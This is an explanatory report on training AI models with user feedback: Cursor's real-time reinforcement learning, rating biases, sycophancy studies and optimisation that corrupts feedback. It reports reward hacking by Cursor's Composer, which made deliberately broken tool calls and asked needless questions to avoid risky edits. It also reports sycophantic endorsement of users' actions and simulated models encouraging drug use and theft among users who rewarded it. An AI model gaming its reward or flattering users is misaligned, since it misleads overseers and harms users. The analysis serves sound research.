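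Honeycutt and colleagues also cite a study of software that recommends academic papers. People who could adjust its settings found the same recommendations more relevant than people who couldn't. A company that judges its controls by user satisfaction could therefore keep a control that doesn't change what the system does.

### How much to leave to the user

The main argument for user control is that users have different preferences. If 60% of users want gentle criticism and 40% want it blunt, the best single default still fails 40% of them. A developer using an A/B test would pick the gentle version, and repeating the test would not help the minority. A setting can serve both groups, and it lets the developer check replies against what each user asked for instead of guessing from clicks.

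Another argument for user control is autonomy, since an adult who wants harsh feedback or an answer without warnings usually knows more about their own situation than a company does. OpenAI's refusal to have its models judge which instructions are good for society rests on this view. According to earlier research that Honeycutt and colleagues review, control can also make people more willing to use an imperfect system, although more complicated controls take more effort and can discourage people from giving feedback.

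However, many users never change a default. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that chose automatically when to use a slower "reasoning" model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day then rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who had previously been able to pick one from a menu. These are the company's own figures from the days after a launch, when many people were trying the new product, but they suggest that the default had determined which model most users used.

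People do change settings that annoy them, as when they set broad allow-rules in Claude Code. The settings they bother to change may be the ones that stop interruptions, including those meant to protect them.

Users can also choose behaviour that harms them. Someone who is convinced that their neighbours are spying on them could tell a chatbot never to question that belief. Anthropic's exception for signs of risk is meant for such cases, but it depends on the model noticing those signs, and the user may have asked it not to look for them. A company that intervenes more readily will protect more of the few people in serious danger, but it will also treat more ordinary users as though they were ill.

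The case for limits is simpler when the harm falls on other people. The novelist can accept the risk of a discouraging review, but when a user has an agent send threats from a connected email account, the recipient bears the risk and cannot change the agent's settings.

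## Training a model on how people respond to it

Training a model on users' reactions can change how it behaves for everyone, while a saved setting changes it for one user. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains this way unusually fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding agent, Composer, and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

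### The five-hour cycle

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulation. The model attempts tasks in copies of real coding environments, and software scores the results. Cursor does this too, but it finds a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer. It therefore adds training on real sessions, in a cycle of five steps:

1. The editor logs what Composer does and how users respond. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words).
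2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training updates the model's weights to raise the reward.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint to see whether it has become significantly worse at anything the tests cover.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

One of the tests in step 4 is CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Users receive the new checkpoints through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them. It is unrelated to Claude Code's Auto mode.

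### Turning reactions into a reward

Feedback is explicit when a user means to judge the system, for example with a thumbs-down. It is implicit when software infers a judgement from what the user does anyway, such as undoing an edit. Some signals fall in between. A programmer who types "no, that's still broken" mainly wants the bug fixed, but the message also contains a clear judgement.

Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems. First, the data don't show for certain which responses people disliked, since a programmer who ignores a suggestion may dislike it or may have been called away. Second, some responses are more likely than others to provoke a reaction, so the ones with feedback are not a representative sample. A system trained on the raw data can learn what makes people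 react instead of what they prefer. The paper proposes a statistical correction for both problems.

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, shows how a company can turn a reaction into a number. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that three rewards are enough: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

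0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gives the model an average reward of 0.15, while showing one with a 10% chance gives −0.15, so the model does better by showing only the first. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The training mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected, which is what this reward was designed to do.

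### The objective and the need for fresh data

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write the objective for Tab as

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], with s drawn from P and a drawn from π_θ

Here θ is the model's weights and s is the situation, such as the code on the screen. P describes how often each situation occurs among users. The model π_θ assigns a probability to each possible action a, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in situation s. J(θ) is the average reward the model receives from its users, which training is meant to increase.

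To find out which way to move the weights, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

The last term is the direction of change in the weights that makes action *a* more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction. Averaged over many users, these small updates raise the expected reward.

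The average must be over actions that the current model takes, because data collected before an update reflect the previous model's behaviour. Suppose the old checkpoint deleted a programmer's comments in 1% of its edits and the new one does so in 30%. Data from the old checkpoint contain few reactions to deleted comments, and so little evidence that users hate the deletions. Data from the current checkpoint, known as on-policy data, would contain thousands of these reactions.

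This is why Cursor needs such a short cycle. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues say that training Composer on older data would be harder and would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Even fresh data are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

### What the A/B tests measured

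Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Cursor has an interest in these figures because it sells Composer, and it did not publish sample sizes or margins of error. Random assignment still makes the A/B tests better evidence than comparing users before and after an update. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

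It is less clear what the improvement consists of. Faster responses may have reduced complaints without any change in code quality. Edits can also persist without being correct. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants left hidden faults in place, many of which a measure of persistence would have counted as successes. The reward probably used measures similar to those in the A/B tests. If so, the tests mainly confirm that training improved the measures it was meant to improve.

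### Broken tool calls

Training on a reward can also produce reward hacking, in which a model raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Cursor describes two cases in Composer.

In the first case, Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

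This could happen without the model planning anything. Each time an honest attempt failed, training made that kind of attempt less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so other actions had to become more likely, and broken calls were the only failures that training never made less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

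### Questions that avoid risky edits

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it did not write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor does want the agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues write that without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

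Cursor has not published the formula, but a simple invented one shows how this can happen. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. A programmer makes a clear but difficult request, which the agent has a 40% chance of getting right. Editing scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher, even though the agent needs no clarification.

One fix would be to subtract 0.3 for each question and add the reward for the edit that follows. The pointless question then earns −0.5, which is worse than editing immediately. If the request is ambiguous and the answer would raise the chance of success to 90%, asking earns 0.5 and remains the better choice. Like the value-of-information rule, this reward depends on what the answer changes.

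Giving the same zero reward for doing nothing works as intended in Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But it doesn't in Composer, where a user who has asked for work gets another question instead.

This matters for oversight because people rely on an agent's questions as a sign that it is unsure what they want. After this training, a question could also mean that the agent was likely to score badly if it attempted the task. The user sees the same request in both cases, and unnecessary questions may lead the user to answer later ones less carefully.

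Composer also shows why the number of clarifying questions an agent asks, which Anthropic counted for Claude Code, is weak evidence that the agent recognises its own uncertainty. A developer could learn more by checking whether the user's answers changed what the agent did next.

Standard tests might not have caught it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes separate tests of how the agent handles ambiguous prompts, interruptions, and questions that need an answer but no edits. An agent that edits too little would do well on the last test. The test with ambiguous prompts could reveal unnecessary questions only if it also included clear prompts.

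### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on the live product, because the model could exploit any part of the system that collects and scores data. They argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

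The argument depends on the condition in that last sentence. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and users' irritation did not correct it. In the first case, users' reactions to broken tool calls never reached training because Cursor had discarded those examples. In the second, engineers noticed that the agent was editing less. Each hack served as a bug report, as Jackson and colleagues say, but someone had to be monitoring the right metric to notice it.

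GitHub had a similar experience with a simpler reward. It originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. Users had accepted those suggestions, so GitHub couldn't detect the problem from their behaviour. It learned of the problem from complaints and started measuring how much accepted text stayed in the final code.

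Developers also sometimes catch reward hacking in simulation before it affects users, as Cursor did with two of its models. During simulated training, Composer 2 began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal, so Cursor's researchers added rewards to discourage such habits. In May 2026 Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks.

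Unlike a simulation, real users provide a check on a reward hack when it annoys them and the annoyance shows up in the data. They help much less when they like the result or cannot see the problem, as with a confident summary of code that contains a hidden fault. A model can also learn to influence the reactions it is scored on.

### Lessons in a written memory

A system can also learn from feedback while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave language models an external memory, where the models wrote short rules of the form "when this happens, do that". The researchers tested this on a simulated bank's customer service. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and a task counted as solved only if the agent left the customer database in the correct state.

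Tablan and colleagues compared three versions of an agent on 97 tasks, attempting each task four times in separate conversations. The first version had no memory. The second was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could write down what to avoid but could not claim to know the right answer. The third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

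Mistral Large's average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. All three versions performed about equally on the first attempt, when the memory was empty. The version with corrections solved 9 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

The rules also worked for models that had not written them. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's. This suggests that the memory contained knowledge about the bank and not just one model's habits.

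The corrections came from the benchmark's answer key and were always right, which can't be guaranteed for any deployed system. The tasks also repeated, so the results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version only once.

A written rule did not guarantee the right behaviour either. With corrections, Mistral Large solved a task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. It had to search the memory, find the relevant rule and apply it, and could fail at any step.

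### Learning from one reaction per task

Small models may have more trouble using a written memory. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, compared written memory with weight updates on long series of related tasks, 1,800 in AI research and 2,000 in office work. The agent worked with files and delivered a finished product, such as a spreadsheet. A language model playing the user then scored and commented on the work once per task, because real users rarely evaluate several attempts at the same job.

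User feedback on a single attempt can tell the agent what was wrong, but it doesn't give the agent a better attempt to learn from. Tan and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), therefore has the agent try the task again. It saves a copy of the workspace before the task begins, and after the user responds, the agent makes seven more attempts in copies of that workspace. A fixed copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a scoring guide and grades the attempts. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

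The table gives results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that people can run on their own machines. "Gain" is the average improvement over the original model during the series, and "new tasks" is the score, out of 100, on 200 separate tasks afterwards.

| Method | What it changes | Research: gain | Research: new tasks | Office: gain | Office: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
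| EvoSkill | Written skills | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | Stored examples | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights, from one attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | Weights, from extra attempts | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE did best throughout, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. But changing the weights had a large advantage only in research. In office work, stored examples did slightly better than the simpler of the two weight-based methods.

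These results are compatible with those from the simulated bank. Tan and colleagues found that their small models often failed to read or carry out the stored skills, which is less of a problem for a model like Claude Sonnet 5. They also scored any work without a valid deliverable as zero, which closes the kind of loophole Composer exploited with its broken tool calls.

In a test of 20 training steps, SRE continued to outperform the original model even when 80% of the feedback was misleading. This is useful if users make mistakes, but it also suggests that the method relies heavily on the model's own interpretation of the task, which could be a drawback for users with unusual wishes. A model grades every attempt that SRE trains on, and the user never sees those attempts.

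### What a person can inspect and undo

| | Learning in the weights | Learning in a written memory |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can read | The feedback, the reward formula and the test results | Each rule |
| Removing one lesson | Usually requires retraining | Delete the rule |
| Undoing everything since Monday | Restore Monday's checkpoint | Restore Monday's copy of the memory |
| Main way to be caught out | A change in behaviour that no test measures | A rule that the model ignores or misapplies |

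Restoring a checkpoint is quick, but it discards every useful improvement made since that checkpoint along with the unwanted behavior. If Cursor had gone back to a version from before Composer began asking excessive questions but kept the same reward, the next few cycles would probably have taught the model the same habit again.

Restoring one model's checkpoint also does not change other models trained on the same sessions. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Grok 4.5, which Cursor developed jointly with SpaceXAI, was trained partly on trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and agents. Cursor does not say whether users' reactions served as rewards, but if those sessions taught Grok a bad habit, restoring an old version of Composer would not remove it from Grok, which is also intended for finance and legal work.

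Someone who reads a written memory can see that a rule such as "when a customer reports a stolen card, close the account" is wrong. But in Tablan and colleagues' experiments, no person curated the memory. Their software also merges rules and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so deleting a bad rule might leave behind another derived from it.

Some methods combine the two. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) turns written feedback from deployment into general lessons and trains them into the weights without using a reward. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before training. The software repeats the original decision with and without each lesson and keeps only the lessons that improve it. This check is automatic, but a person could read the lessons at the same point, while they are still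 in plain language and easy to delete.

### Whether learning should wait for people

Behdin and colleagues argue that waiting for people to decide when a model should learn makes the model perform worse than it could. Their argument applies to systems that cannot learn everything they need before release but still receive a reward afterwards. Such a system's situation keeps changing because its own actions alter what users do, outside conditions shift, the people in charge revise their goals, and cases arise that nobody foresaw.

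A fixed model therefore gets worse until somebody retrains it, and then starts to get worse again. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, loses one percentage point a week and returns to 80% after retraining every ten weeks. It averages about 75%, roughly five points below a model that kept up with the changes. Behdin and colleagues want the system to decide when and how to update, without human intervention.

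Their evidence includes a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning still works. They also cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed software that learned from each match between a driver and a passenger. The software brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. But Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested the software extensively before using it everywhere.

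Their other main example is Tab. Cursor compared the new Tab model with its predecessor, but did not compare continual training with, say, monthly retraining on the same amount of data. The results show that learning from users can help, but not how much of the benefit depends on updating the model quickly.

On safety, Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model is not a safe alternative, because it either deteriorates or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learning system goes wrong. This is a good argument against testing a model once and leaving it unchanged for years, but it doesn't address the option of frequent updates that people check first.

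They also assume that people can trust the reward, and they give acceptance rates as an example of reliable feedback. GitHub stopped focusing only on acceptance rates because doing so could reward the wrong suggestions. A model that learns faster from a flawed reward also picks up the wrong behavior sooner.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement that gives people a larger role. The system learns while in use, and researchers analyse the data and revise the learning algorithm between deployments. The paper is concerned with systems such as phone apps that prompt people to look after their health, where a bad experiment can harm users or drive them away. Tablan and colleagues likewise list a new round of safety evaluation among the drawbacks of every weight update.

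How much users lose by waiting depends on how quickly the model improves. If a review had delayed Cursor's entire measured gain by one day, users would have had one more day of edits that persisted about 2% less often. Repeated delays would do more harm, because the data would go stale and the model would learn less from each update. They would matter most after a sudden change, such as a new version of a popular programming library that makes the model's old suggestions wrong.

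Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours to judge a complete result. Feedback would then arrive more slowly, and a few hours of review would lengthen the cycle proportionally less than they do now.

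## What user ratings measure and what they miss

However often a company retrains its model on user feedback, the result depends on what that feedback measures. A thumbs-up usually means that someone liked an answer soon after reading it, but the developer wants to know whether the answer helped, and an answer that people liked may not have helped them. In one experiment, shoppers rated a chatbot's service 3.74 out of 5 on average just after choosing a product. Their average rating fell to 2.65 after those who had bought one learned whether it met their needs.

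### Ratings that come too early

For that experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) gave each participant a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products that didn't show their features. Participants asked a chatbot about the features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement and chose to keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

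About 100 people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and about 100 others used one trained on ratings that accounted for a simulated outcome of the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |

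In the last row, a product that fails the requirement scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. The first chatbot left its users slightly worse off than if they had bought nothing. But the first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so an A/B test using only those ratings would have shown almost no difference.

The shoppers were not spending their own money, and a language model replaced human raters during training, so the gaps may differ in size in real shopping. In real chat windows, too, the rating prompt normally appears before the user has acted on the advice.

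### Faults that users cannot see

Waiting helps only if users discover the fault. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not learn that the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Hidden faults in code pose a similar problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who left a fault in the agent's code were usually confident in the result, and many would presumably have given it a thumbs-up.

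Users can also give good answers low ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) note that a correct answer may frustrate users who do not understand it, while a plausible answer with a subtle error may satisfy them. They call this a fundamental challenge for any evaluation based on feedback.

### The few who rate

Nam and colleagues studied 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in 2025. The developers could rate every response but did so in only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. Most had little reason to interrupt their work to rate a response.

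The small sample of users who rate answers is a bigger problem because it isn't random. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an answer and 200 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44% even though 80% of users were satisfied.

Now suppose a friendlier checkpoint gives equally good answers, but its friendliness leads 2% of satisfied users to rate them. The developer receives 16 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and approval rises to 62% although no more users are satisfied. An A/B test would not remove this error, because the two versions can still differ in which users leave ratings.

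*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a statistical correction that estimates, topic by topic, how likely users are to leave feedback. In simulations, the uncorrected average differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected average differed by 4 to 13. The correction relies on prior estimates of how often satisfied users give a thumbs-up and how far complaints outweigh praise. A company would have to obtain these estimates separately, for example by surveying a random sample of users.

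Software can also infer reactions from what people type. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each message that followed a response, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Nam and colleagues suggest that users often have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by thanking the assistant. This method covers more users than ratings do but has its own bias toward negative reactions.

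### Pleasant answers and useful ones

A single rating does not separate how useful an answer was from how pleasant it was to read. Sycophantic answers, which agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, can be pleasant to read without being useful.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

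Overall, the paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. On 3,027 general advice questions, the median model took a side only 885 times. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined over successive generations of models but has not disappeared.

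Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a critical model.

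The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
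| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The live chat was closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, but a single conversation still reduced willingness to repair the conflict by about 10% and raised the likelihood of returning to the model by about 13%. A developer who looked only at the last three rows would choose the sycophantic model.

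In the second experiment, people rated the same text 0.64 points higher when they believed a human had written it, but this belief made no significant difference to how much the text changed their view of the conflict. People can therefore rate advice lower because they think an AI wrote it and still be swayed by it just as much.

These experiments measured intentions straight after the exchange, so they cannot show whether anyone later apologised less. They also compared endorsement only with criticism, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism more than liking for flattery.

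*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested an ordinary model, an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. The ordinary model did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones on satisfaction, trust or respect. Users in this study rated a model lower for being objective but not higher for extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary model was already agreeable enough.

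*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about why people like such answers. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. When people could choose between response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. In a three-week study, users of sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real-life interactions.

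Feeling understood is a real benefit, and someone who wants comfort after an argument may be right to rate a comforting answer highly. But a developer who sees only the thumbs-up may take it as evidence that the advice was good.

### How users rate conversations that may disempower them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader problem, disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, they consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

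One Claude model first filtered out conversations where these kinds of potential were hardly relevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger Claude model then graded the remaining 110,233 conversations for each kind of potential, from none to severe. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort beliefs. For value judgements, the grade is severe when a user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, and for actions, when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

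Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked, estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

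To see how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 560,000 other conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. They stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, even though some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of those beliefs.

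### What the disempowerment study can show

The first result is informative because users who noticed and disliked these exchanges should have rated them lower. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and users who leave ratings may not be typical. Anthropic was also using its own models to study its own product. It had little commercial reason to want this finding about ratings, though it had an interest in finding that severe cases were rare.

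The apparent reversal in ratings after users acted is weaker evidence that opinions change than Liang and colleagues' experiment, in which the same people rated the same service twice. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same users over time. They also identified many regretted actions by the user's expression of regret, which partly selects for low ratings. Similarly, they used statements such as "you've opened my eyes" to help identify false beliefs, and someone who writes that is likely to leave a thumbs-up. People who regretted an action but never returned to say so do not appear in the regret category.

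The classifiers were also imperfect. A human labeller graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave the same grade in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The researchers had only a handful of examples to check the classifiers for harm that had already happened. They found none for value judgements, so the low ratings in that category depend on a classifier they had not tested on any true case.

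It is also unclear whether users are wrong to like these exchanges. In a separate test, the researchers scored answers with a preference model, which is software trained to predict which answers people will prefer. One invented user had a report due at five, had not eaten by one o'clock and asked the AI to "just decide for me". An answer that told the user exactly what to do scored 0.838, while one that offered much the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. The study's grading system counted the first answer as disempowering, but a tired and hungry person might reasonably prefer it.

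Across 360 invented conversations of this kind, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. That training may have offset some of the bias in raw ratings, but it did not lead to answers that respected users' autonomy more.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

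A company can measure engagement (what people click on, reply to or spend time on) instead of asking for ratings. Social media companies have done this for years. The best-known risk is that people may engage with things they would rather not see.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

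Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the other set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that judged the feed by time spent would have counted it as a clear success, although users said they wanted fewer political tweets of the kind it selected.

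Ranking by stated preferences also had a drawback. When the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Using low hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets largely avoided the problem, but a test with so few tweets per person is weak evidence about a full-sized feed.

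The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and a feed differs from an assistant that answers questions. The comparison is still relevant to chatbots, because a company that measures success by how often users return will rate a model higher if people come back for flattery.

### When feedback is good evidence

Complaints are often more informative than praise. A user who complains that a file is missing, for example, has identified something a developer can check. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also says that a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a sycophantic update of GPT-4o.

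Complaints are less useful for measuring overall satisfaction. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found in two product surveys that many satisfied customers left negative comments, probably because they hoped the company would fix a particular fault. Nam and colleagues likewise recommend using the tone of messages mainly to find conversations worth investigating, not as a complete measure of quality. When people checked a sample of the software's tone labels, they agreed with 85% of the negative ones and 69% of the positive ones.

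Users' behaviour can be better evidence than their praise when a mistake would cause them problems. A user may praise a summary because it sounds confident, but a programmer who keeps a model's edit has to work with the resulting code. A persuasive presentation is therefore less likely to be enough to get an edit kept, although programmers also keep edits whose faults they don't notice. Lingering over an infuriating tweet is much weaker evidence of what someone wants, because it has almost no consequences for them and may not be a decision.

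Delayed ratings capture some of what early ones miss. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes kept its rating after buyers learned what they had bought, and far fewer of them returned the product. The method works because the simulated outcomes depend on the product's real features, so exaggerating them doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. Asking real customers a week later would make the simulation unnecessary, but fewer would answer, and a company that retrains every few hours would have to wait much longer for its data.

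Delaying the rating helps most when users can later find out that they were wrong. Someone who bought the wrong television will find out when they unpack it. But a chatbot may persuade someone that their neighbours are spying on them, and that person may still be grateful for the advice a month later.

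## How optimisation can corrupt the feedback it depends on

A system that learns from user ratings can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing what its raters believe and want. For example, someone who is still grateful for false advice a month later will keep rating it highly. The system can also learn to identify users who already reward bad answers. In one set of simulations, models trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to encourage drug use and theft among the few users who rewarded it, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

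### Making users easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) described an early version of the problem. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its measured accuracy by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

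Such an incentive can exist without affecting a system's behaviour until the training method changes. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent trained only for immediate reward should not cooperate, and under basic training the agents almost never did. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, many agents learned to cooperate, partly because this selection favoured agents benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

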